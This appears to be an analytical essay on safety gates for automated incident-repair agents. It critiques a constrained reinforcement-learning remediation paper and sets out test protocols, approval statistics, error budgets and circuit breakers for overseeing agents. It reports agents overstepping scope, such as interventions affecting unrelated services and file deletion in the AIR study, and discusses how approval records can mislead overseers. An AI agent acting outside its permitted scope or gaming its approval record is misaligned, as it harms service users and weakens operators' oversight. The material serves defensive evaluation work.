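In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) train and test a gate that decides whether to carry out a repair in an application made of many small services. The operator sets a limit on the false-remediation rate, and the system tries to resolve as many incidents as it can within that limit.

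They compare the system with a runbook, here a fixed list giving the usual repair for each type of fault. The system resolved 78.6% of incidents and the runbook 76.1%, with false-remediation rates of 11.2% and 18.3%. But the system also handed 36.5% of its decisions to a person, while the runbook handed over none. Much of what follows is about how far these handoffs explain the other two differences. All the data are simulated, and the company Chuchiang Data supported the work.

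### How the system chooses

The agent has 12 repair actions, of which four to six apply to any one type of fault. It can also escalate, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and a penalty for a failed repair. The problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a single budget, which limits false remediations, and no separate budget for the engineer's time.

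For each possible repair, the system estimates three risks:

- Blast radius comes from a map of which services depend on each other. The system learns from past actions which services showed unusual delays, errors or load within 60 seconds.
- Irreversibility is one minus the predicted chance of undoing the action within a time limit.
- Uncertainty is the amount by which five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

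Each risk has its own threshold, and the system rejects an action that exceeds any of them. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, which may both have a 70% chance of success. Restarting the database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

The system then ranks the remaining repairs. Predicted success, based on the eight most similar past incidents, makes up 60% of a repair's score, and a value learned from the whole log makes up the rest. The escalation gate then estimates the benefit of asking a person, using the on-call load, the importance of the service, the severity of the incident, the confidence in the diagnosis and how central the service is. The repair runs only if its score is higher than this estimate. If every repair has failed the risk check, the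 agent escalates or waits.

### The payment-service case

In the paper's worked example, a network fault cuts the payment service off from other services. The diagnosis has a confidence of 0.72, the on-call load is 0.45 and the service is highly critical. The runbook would restart the service, which could corrupt payments in progress and spread the failure to six other services.

| | Blast radius | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Decision |
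|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the payment service | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.38 | Reject, because the irreversibility threshold is 0.55 |
| Drain its connections | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 | Execute |

Draining usually means sending a program no new requests while it finishes the old ones. The score for draining exceeded the estimated benefit of escalation (0.38), so the agent went ahead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. A gate with a fixed escalation threshold would have sent the case to an engineer.

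The restart was the action that best matched the fault, but it failed the check because the estimated chance of undoing it was 41%. It would have passed at 45%. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, but the published training algorithm has no step for setting it.

### Learning from a simulated operator

Trying out repairs on a live service could cause outages, so the system learns only from a log of past decisions. Dai and colleagues generated this log on Train Ticket, a test application that imitates a ticket-booking site. Their version had 41 services, and they injected 1,664 faults of 11 types. A simulated operator usually chose a suitable action, but picked one at random a quarter of the time and sometimes escalated. Each action ran on an isolated copy of the application and counted as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds.

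The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, because the log has little data on their effects. Removing this correction raised the false-remediation rate from 11.2% to 14.1%.

The log contains 8,320 decisions, about five per fault, and 15% of them (roughly 1,248) formed the test set. The researchers don't say whether they kept decisions about the same fault together when they split the log. If they split it at random, about 99% of the test decisions would share a fault with at least one training decision. The search for similar past incidents could then find the test incident itself, which would make the results too optimistic.

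### The main results

The table gives averages over five training runs. The last three rows before the full system are versions of it with one part changed.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False-remediation rate | Decisions escalated | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 138 |
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 154 |
| Imitation of the simulated operator | 75.8% | 18.0% | 1.4% | 138 |
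| Conservative Q-learning, no safety limit | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% | 146 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% | 131 |
| Basic constrained model, one overall cost | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 132 |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 133 |
| No risk check | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 150 |
| Fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 136 |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 126 |

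Dai and colleagues report 39% fewer false remediations than with the runbook. Compared with the fixed threshold, the reduction is only about 10%, with 17% fewer escalations.

The paper also doesn't state the denominator of the false-remediation rate. If the rate covers all decisions, including escalated ones, then 11.2 failures per 100 decisions come from the 63.5 that the agent kept, a failure rate of 17.6%, hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%. Escalating 36.5% of the runbook's decisions at random, as in the earlier coin-toss example, would leave 11.6 failures per 100, which is almost as good. If the rate covers only executed repairs, random escalation would leave it at 18.3%, and the fall to 11.2% would be a real improvement in the repairs the agent executes.

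The share of incidents resolved is also hard to interpret, because it includes those that simulated engineers resolved after an escalation, and the paper doesn't report how often they succeeded. If escalations make up the same share of incidents as of decisions, and the engineers resolved more than 83% of the cases they received, then the agent resolved a smaller share of its own cases than the runbook did. If the engineers resolved all of their cases, the agent's share would be 66%.

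The paper also doesn't say how long escalations took. It gives no unit for recovery time, though seconds seem likely given the payment example. If so, and again treating each decision as one incident, the average escalation took at most 345 seconds (126 divided by 0.365), even if the agent's own repairs took no time. An operator whose engineers need ten minutes would get a much longer average recovery time. Adding 33 seconds to each escalation would cancel the system's advantage over the runbook.

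### Comparing methods at the same escalation rate

A method can reduce failures just by escalating more often, so Dai and colleagues also adjusted five of the methods to escalate about 34% of decisions.

| Method | Decisions escalated | Incidents resolved | False-remediation rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 34.0% | 76.2% | 14.8% | 142 |
| CPO | 34.3% | 77.1% | 13.8% | 137 |
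| Basic constrained model | 33.8% | 76.6% | 14.5% | 141 |
| Fixed threshold | 34.6% | 76.8% | 14.1% | 139 |
| Full system | 34.5% | 78.4% | 11.4% | 128 |

The paper's best evidence is the comparison at equal escalation rates, where the full system has 19% fewer false remediations than the fixed threshold, whichever denominator applies. It also resolves slightly more incidents. Because both methods escalate equally often, a slower human response would affect their recovery times about equally. So the full system seems better at choosing which decisions to hand over, at least on this simulated workload.

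The margin is small for a test of this size, though. The gap of 2.7 percentage points has a sampling error of about 2.6 points if all 1,248 test decisions count, and about 3.2 if only the executed ones do. Comparing the two methods decision by decision would reduce this error, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. Its error figures describe variation between training runs, not sampling error.

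The table's figures also suggest that the false-remediation rate is measured per executed repair, not per decision. When CPO's escalation rate rose from 28.4% to 34.3%, its false-remediation rate rose too, from 13.2% to 13.8%. The same happened with the basic constrained model. Escalating more decisions should not increase the number of failed repairs, so a rate per decision should have fallen. A rate per executed repair can rise if the additional escalated decisions were safer than average. However, the changes are small enough to be chance.

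The matched comparison leaves out the version with a single combined risk score, which is needed to test whether three separate thresholds help. Dai and colleagues write that combining the risks raises the false-remediation rate by 36%, but the combined-score version also escalated less than half as often as the full system. A fairer comparison is with the full system at a looser safety limit, where it escalated 18.4% of decisions and had a false-remediation rate of 16.2%. The combined-score version escalated fewer decisions (15.2%), had a lower false-remediation rate (also 15.2%) and resolved the same share of incidents to within 0.1 percentage points. There are good reasons for separate thresholds, such as protecting data that nobody can restore, but these results don't show that separate thresholds reduce failures.

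### What a stricter limit costs

The operator controls the system by setting the limit on false remediations. Dai and colleagues report results at three limits. The remaining columns are calculated from their figures, per 1,000 decisions.

| Limit | Reported rate | Incidents resolved | Escalations | Failures if the rate covers all decisions | Failures if it covers executed repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
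| 0.20 | 0.162 | 76.8% | 184 | 162 | 132 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 78.6% | 365 | 112 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 80.3% | 482 | 78 | 40 |

In the last column, every decision that the agent didn't escalate counts as an executed repair, because the paper doesn't report how often the agent waited or did nothing.

If the rate covers all decisions, tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.10 adds 181 escalations and avoids 50 false remediations, or about 3.6 escalations for each one avoided. Tightening it further to 0.05 adds 117 escalations and avoids 34 more, or about 3.4 each. On the other reading, the two ratios are 3.0 and 3.8. This matters to an operator choosing a limit, because the second step takes slightly fewer escalations per false remediation avoided than the first on one reading, and noticeably more on the other.

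If each escalation adds ten minutes of waiting, as in the earlier examples, 3.6 escalations add 36 minutes. Assuming the engineer makes no mistakes, a stricter limit would then shorten incidents on average only if a false remediation adds more than 36 minutes. She would also spend 18 minutes reviewing, at five minutes per request.

Dai and colleagues call the limit a "hard operational requirement", but the system exceeded two of the three limits. Its rate was 0.112 under a limit of 0.10 and 0.078 under a limit of 0.05. Chance could explain the first excess, since with about 1,248 decisions the 95% range around 0.112 is roughly 0.09 to 0.13, but it is unlikely to explain the second. An operator who needs a rate of 5% would have to set the limit below 0.05 and check the resulting rate. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for controlling the rate is not a formal guarantee, because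 it depends on the training log covering the situations the system will meet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns against confusing this kind of training with a hard safety filter.

The published algorithm may have a more basic problem. It adjusts the penalty for harm using the average harm of the logged actions, which doesn't change when the agent's policy does. If the simulated operator's failure rate was above the limit, the penalty would keep rising without affecting which actions the agent prefers. Changing the limit did change the results, so the researchers' software probably does something the published algorithm leaves out.

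### When the engineer is busy

The escalation gate sends requests for help less often as the on-call load rises. The paper doesn't define the load scale, for example by giving the number of open requests that a value of 0.8 represents.

| On-call load | Escalated by the load-sensitive gate | Escalated by the fixed gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 7.2% |

In Dai and colleagues' figures, the fixed gate reduces its escalations by 81% and the load-sensitive gate by 90%, although they describe the fixed gate as barely reducing them. At a load of 0.8, the load-sensitive gate saves the engineer another 44 requests per 1,000 decisions.

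The paper gives no false-remediation rate for that load, so it contains no direct evidence that the gate is safe when it rarely escalates. In the main table, every method that escalated less than 4% of decisions had a rate of at least 18%. None of those methods had the three risk thresholds, which still apply under load, so the full system might do better. However, when the thresholds rule out every repair, the agent can only escalate or wait, and a gate that rarely escalates would leave it waiting while users suffer. A breakdown of failed repairs, waits and unresolved incidents at each load would show which happens.

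It is also unclear how the gate learned to escalate less when engineers are busy. It was trained on repairs that the simulated operator executed, with failed repairs treated as cases for escalating and successful ones as cases for acting. But whether a restart works on an isolated copy of the application should not depend on how busy an engineer is.

One possible explanation is that the log records outcomes for only some decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a bank that can find out whether a card payment was fraudulent only if it accepted the payment. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, in such settings, training only on the accepted cases can optimize the wrong objective.

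The simulated operator escalates more often when load is high and the diagnosis is doubtful, which could make busy periods look safe. Suppose the operator faces 100 repairs with a doubtful diagnosis, of which 40% would fail, and 100 with a clear one, of which 10% would fail. In a quiet period the operator executes them all, and 25% fail. In a busy period the operator escalates 75 of the doubtful ones, and only 16% of the remaining 125 fail, although the repairs are no safer. The gate also receives the confidence in the diagnosis, so it can correct for this if it models the effect of confidence accurately. Real operators also act on unlogged information, such as a colleague's warning, which the gate could not correct for.

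*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* recommends managing people's capacity explicitly, and Zhang and colleagues do so by setting upper and lower limits on the expert's share of cases. A lower limit set specifically for busy periods would have kept the gate's escalation rate from falling to 2.8%. Cutting escalations may still be right if overloaded engineers review badly, as in Turan's model, but Dai and colleagues describe no such decline in their simulated reviewers.

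### How realistic the faults are

Dai and colleagues describe their fault types as aligned with those of the public benchmark in *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Both have 11 types, but they share only six, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets. The benchmark's other five are programming errors, including wrong parameters and missing function calls. Dai and colleagues left these out and added faults such as killed programs and wrong clocks. Their experiment therefore has no incident like the faulty checkout release. They also acknowledge that their fixed list of actions cannot specify which version to return to.

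Many injected faults do no visible harm. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, injected 9,152 faults into Train Ticket and could confirm an effect on users in only 1,430 of them, or 16%. Dai and colleagues don't report checking whether their faults affected users. If some were harmless or went away by themselves, a repair that did nothing could count as successful. Testing a policy that never acts would show how often this happened, but the ten methods in the main table don't include one.

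The quality of the diagnosis also matters. When the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 10% of test incidents, the system's false-remediation rate rose from 11.2% to 12.8%, while the runbook's rate was 20.6%. With 30% of causes replaced, the system's rate rose to 15.1%. These increases are modest, but real diagnosis can be wrong much more often. On Fang and colleagues' faults, the best of 11 diagnostic methods ranked the right cause first only 37% of the time. Random causes may also be easier to handle than realistic mistakes, which tend to point to a service that looks unhealthy.

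A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and other methods on 302 incidents in an online shop. The strongest models, which could look up similar incidents, identified the faulty service in 91% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 37% to 60%. Even when the methods that proposed repairs correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair 40% to 62% of the time. For example, a method might correctly find that a service can't look up network addresses, then propose restarting the service when the lookup itself needs repair.

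Qi and colleagues' results suggest that proposing the right action is still difficult, although Dai and colleagues argue that it is easier than deciding whether to act, which they consider the main obstacle to automated repair. Even a perfect gate would have to refuse about half the proposals from an agent like Qi and colleagues', and an engineer would have to find the repair in those cases.

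## Testing a gate and adjusting it in operation

Dai and colleagues' experiment left unclear whether the gate picks out the risky decisions and whether some faults would have ended without a repair. Two extra test conditions could have settled these doubts, and an operator testing a gate can include both conditions from the start.

### A test protocol

The test needs a copy of the production system, simulated customers and a way to inject the same faults repeatedly. The same agent then faces these faults under each of six conditions.

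| Condition | What happens to a proposed repair | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing, because the agent is off | How many incidents end by themselves |
| No gate | It runs immediately | The agent's unguarded speed and harm |
| Rules only | Rules allow or refuse it | The effect of the rules |
| Rules with dry run | Rules also check the predicted effects | The value of the preview |
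| Rules with human approval | Rules refuse some repairs and hold others for a reviewer | The value and cost of review |
| Rules with random holds | As above, but chance decides which repairs to hold | Whether the gate holds the risky ones |

The last two conditions should escalate the same share of decisions, as in Dai and colleagues' matched comparison.

The model, prompts, tools and permissions must stay the same throughout, because changing the model can matter more than changing the gate. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had agents look after an application for 90 minutes while about sixty faults arrived, many overlapping. One agent design increased degraded customer traffic by half compared with taking no action, but the same design reduced it by 6.5% when it used a different language model.

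Two gates should be compared incident by incident. Suppose the same 200 incidents are run under both, and the agent does harm in 30 with rules only and in 18 with a dry run added. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference is −0.3 to 12.3 points, so the difference could be chance. If the agent did harm in 14 incidents under both gates, in 16 only without the dry run, and in 4 only with it, the paired interval is 1.7 to 10.3 points, which excludes zero. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so each incident needs several runs under each gate.

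A simulated reviewer lets testers vary delay and load separately. For each held action, the test draws a waiting time from the operator's own logs and approves or refuses with set error rates. Useful variations are waits of zero, five, ten and 20 minutes, requests that arrive in bursts, and a catch rate that falls as workload rises. Real engineers should then judge a smaller sample, because a simulated reviewer is only as accurate as its settings.

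Faults in a test have to last until somebody repairs them, or the test can't measure the harm caused by waiting for approval. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, a fault hit a shop's checkout service at minute 62, and the agent rolled the service back at minute 65. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 72, so a ten-minute wait for approval would have delayed the rollback until three minutes after the fault was gone.

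The operator should test each gate at several thresholds to compare the achievable combinations of harm, time to mitigate and review minutes. Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole incidents, because the actions within an incident often share one diagnosis. The operator should choose a threshold using one set of incidents and report its results on another.

### What operations benchmarks measure

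Existing benchmarks provide faults and test applications but leave out most of the human side. AIOpsLab, for example, has 86 tasks according to *AOI* (2026), and only 13 of them require the agent to mitigate a failure. The rest cover detection, localisation and root-cause analysis.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 20 repair tasks and compares it with 12 others. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the rules of SRE-Marathon.

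| Benchmark | A mitigation succeeds if | Treatment of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up afterwards | No check for collateral damage listed |
| ITBench | The alert clears | No check for collateral damage listed |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No check for collateral damage listed |
| Incident-Arena | Service recovers under continued traffic and the repair survives a restart | A repair outside the permitted scope fails |
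| SRE-Marathon | The symptom disappears and stays away while the fault is active | Attempting a forbidden operation halves the run's score |

None of Fu and colleagues' eight criteria for comparing benchmarks concerns human approval. SRE-Marathon has a policy layer that can reject an action, but it doesn't hold actions for a person to review. An operator would therefore have to add the simulated reviewer to any of these benchmarks.

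The penalties are also too crude to compare gates. SRE-Marathon halves the score once, whether the agent attempts one forbidden operation or a hundred. No agent attempted any, so this penalty did not affect the ranking. By a separate, more informative measure, 35% of one agent's interventions affected services outside the incident the agent was trying to fix.

Incident-Arena's checks come closest to what a gate test needs. After each repair, the benchmark runs three minutes of traffic and either restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds. An agent that does nothing must also fail every task. The best configuration passed 64.3% of trials. But all 20 tasks contain a real fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent tries to repair a healthy system after a false alarm.

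The type of injected fault also matters. *SREGym* (2026) recommends injecting defects, such as faulty code, rather than symptoms, such as dropped network packets. If a tool keeps dropping packets, only stopping the tool fixes the problem, and a rollback that would work in production has no effect. Tian and colleagues send some faulty changes through the normal release process after they have passed basic tests, so a rollback is an option.

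Tests on recorded incidents take fewer resources to run but suit only diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lets agents query saved snapshots of 754 cases. A snapshot does not change after a restart, so it cannot show whether a gate stopped a harmful restart.

### Shadow mode and its limits

In shadow mode, the agent investigates live incidents and proposes repairs, and the gate decides on each proposal, but no repair is carried out. Engineers handle the incidents as usual. This shows how many requests engineers would get per shift, how those requests cluster and how often the agent would break a rule, without risk to customers. The engineers should not see the proposals until the incident is over, so that their decisions stay independent of the agent's.

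Shadow mode cannot show what an unexecuted repair would have done. Suppose the agent proposes 200 repairs. The engineer makes the same repair in 120 cases, and it works in 100. In the other 80 cases the engineer does something else, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if none of its 80 repairs would have worked, to 90%, if all of them would have. A longer trial does not narrow this range unless the agent and the engineers agree more often.

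Even when the agent and the engineer agree, an earlier rollback might have had a different result. Later proposals in the same incident are less informative still, because they respond to a system that the engineer has already changed.

Replaying old incidents has similar limits. Ghosh and colleagues use replay to compare versions of Diviner, Meta's diagnostic agent. They preserve the original alert, saved query responses, and the versions of the model and procedures. They withhold reports written after the incident because these would reveal the answer. Replay cannot recover unsaved evidence or reproduce the incident's permissions, overloaded tools and timing. New versions therefore also need approval from an owner and monitoring during later incidents.

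*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should increase only when an evaluation at the same level of authority shows recovery and acceptable side effects. Good results in shadow mode would then justify letting the agent propose actions to engineers, but not execute them. The next step could be a live trial limited to reversible actions, with incidents randomly assigned to the old or new gate.

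### What Diviner's production results show

Live operation shows outcomes but usually not their causes. At Meta, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third as long in incidents with Diviner's help as in those without it. In the groups that had written their own diagnostic procedures, the reduction was 52% (95% interval 46% to 58%). Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was about 15% lower.

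Those intervals don't account for differences in incident mix or adoption. Typical mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold between and within types of cause, so a moderate difference in the mix of incidents could produce a large gap. Engineers might have used Diviner mainly for long, difficult incidents, which would hide some of its benefit, or the teams with the best monitoring might have adopted it first, which would exaggerate the benefit.

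A controlled comparison supports part of the causal claim. Ghosh and colleagues gave the same historical incidents to Claude alone and to Claude with Diviner's procedures, tools and coordination software. Diviner raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 20) and cut the agent's average running time by 52%. This is a different measure from the 52% reduction in mitigation time, and the matching figures are a coincidence.

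The comparison shows that the added software improves diagnosis, which could plausibly shorten incidents. Because Diviner only advises, its results support giving engineers a good diagnostic agent but don't show how many harmful repairs a gate would stop.

### The time that automated safeguards take

A safeguard that uses a language model can add noticeable delay. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that checks for harm after an agent acts. If it finds harm, it has the agent contain the damage and then write a rule to block similar actions in future. The table gives average times in seconds.

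| Type of agent | Agent's own work | Check | Containment and recovery | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Uses a web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

The checks also made safe tasks take 1.44 times as long in the simulated home and 1.40 times as long in the browser.

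Taneja and Weber's rule-based gate takes a median of 68 milliseconds per command. Over 20 actions, that adds 1.4 seconds, while an eight-second model check would add almost three minutes. Xiao and colleagues suggest using simple rules to decide which actions need the slower check, or running it in parallel with the agent's work. For incident repair, using rules to select actions for the slower check seems better when the actions are irreversible, because a parallel check may finish too late to stop them.

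AIR has this problem because it checks for harm only after the action. When an agent deleted files, AIR could prevent a repeat but could not restore them. It also ends the original task after containing the damage. During an outage, this would leave the service down until an engineer took over. None of the agents in the experiment repaired online services, so the times are only a rough guide.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but a system with a 3.5% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. An operator can use this calculation to work out how much evidence is needed before relaxing a gate.

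### How many clean approvals are enough

Suppose a gate holds every restart for approval, and the operator wants to let restarts run automatically once the agent has proved reliable. If each restart fails independently with probability ε, the chance of *N* restarts in a row without a failure is (1 − ε)^*N*. With ε = 5%, that chance first drops below 5% at *N* = 59, so 59 clean approvals in a row rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ten clean approvals, which Taneja and Weber call a common rule of thumb, rule out only rates above about 26% at the same confidence.

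If each failure resets the count to zero, the expected number of approvals before the agent reaches *N* in a row is

(1 − *s*^*N*) / ((1 − *s*) × *s*^*N*), where *s* = 1 − ε

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals if the agent fails at exactly that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

An agent that fails less often qualifies sooner. With a 1% failure rate, an agent needs 81 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row without a failure. In the earlier example with 60 restarts and ten failovers a month, that would take about six weeks for restarts and eight months for failovers. With a 5% failure rate, it needs 392 approvals on average, which would take more than six months for restarts and more than three years for failovers.

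Resetting the count also weakens the test. The 95% confidence applies only to a single series of 59 approvals chosen in advance. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time should not qualify, but it has a better than even chance of reaching 59 in a row within its first 392 approvals. With enough attempts, even a much worse agent will eventually qualify. A sounder rule sets the sample size in advance and allows a few failures. At most one failure in 93 restarts, or two in 124, gives the same 95% confidence.

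All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Fifty-nine restarts of one service during one outage may be closer to a single observation, so the operator should count incidents rather than restarts, and the incidents should cover different services and causes.

### Approvals that prove little

A reviewer's approval does not show that a proposal was safe. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the gate records a failure only when the reviewer refuses a proposal. If she catches every harmful proposal, the agent has a 0.2% chance of getting through its first 59 proposals without a recorded failure. If she approves almost everything and catches only a fifth of the harmful proposals, the chance is 30%.

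Careful review can also make an agent's record misleading. If only executed repairs count, the record improves when the reviewer rejects the agent's worst proposals, and the operator then relies on that record to remove the review. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record measures the failure rate with review, but the operator needs the rate without it. They know of no way to calculate one from the other using only the approval log.

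The operator can collect better evidence by counting every justified refusal as a failure and by checking later whether each approved repair worked without causing damage elsewhere. It can also add known bad proposals to the review queue, with execution blocked, to measure how many the reviewer catches. As another check, a second engineer could review a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

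Ruling out a rare catastrophe takes far more evidence than any approval log is likely to contain. For a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the order database, it takes about 30,000 clean trials. Fifty-nine clean restarts may be enough when a bad restart wastes a minute, but 59 clean deletions provide almost no evidence about whether the next one will be a disaster. Taneja and Weber's gate therefore never lets 13 of its 33 classes of action run unattended, however good the agent's record.

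Testing more permissions also increases the expected number of gates relaxed by mistake. If 100 kinds of action all had a failure rate right at the limit, testing each one at 95% confidence would wrongly relax the gate for about five of them.

### Tightening the gate again

A service with a target of 99.9% availability has an error budget of about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes also setting an error budget for the quality of an agent's decisions and reducing the agent's autonomy as that budget runs out.

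An operator might allow ten failed repairs in every 500 automatic restarts. After five failures, the gate could hold restarts whenever the diagnosis is uncertain, and after ten it could hold all of them. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would reach the limit of ten in about 3% of periods, compared with about 93% for an agent with a rate of 3%. Five failures in one afternoon should trigger the tighter rule immediately, even at the start of a period.

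Telukunta and colleagues' three studies look at past failures, available tools and public deployments, so they don't test whether adjusting autonomy in this way reduces harm. The budget also misses failures that nobody detects, and a tighter gate sends people more requests just when the agent is making more mistakes. The operator should check beforehand that reviewers could handle the extra requests, or let the agent do less.

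An error budget works over weeks, which is too slow to stop an agent that keeps restarting the wrong service. Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker, together with rate limits on the agent's actions, is meant to stop such loops.

A breaker can open after only a few failures. Suppose the diagnosis is wrong in 10% of incidents, and repairs always fail when it is wrong and fail 20% of the time when it is right. After one failed repair, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is 36%. After two it is 74%, and after three it is 93%, so stopping after two failures would be reasonable in this example. The breaker should also count failures across services and agents, since one wrong diagnosis can lead to a single failed restart in each of 20 services. Once the breaker opens, the agent can keep collecting evidence and proposing actions, but a person has to approve each one.

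Some changes make the old evidence unreliable before anything goes wrong.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | Failure rate and stated confidence | Injected incidents, then a period in shadow mode |
| New architecture or data format | Blast radius and reversibility | Dry runs and undo on a test copy |
| New reviewers or shift pattern | Response time and catch rate | Waiting times and planted bad proposals |
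| New gate rules | Catch rate and false holds | Recent proposals, run through the old and new rules |

A new model should not inherit its predecessor's permissions until it has passed the same tests, because the results in SRE-Marathon changed so much with the model. Small software updates can also change how a gate behaves. Taneja and Weber report three faults in successive releases that made their gate classify some harmless commands as dangerous. Each entry in the approval log should therefore record the versions of the agent and the gate, so the operator can tell which approvals are still valid.
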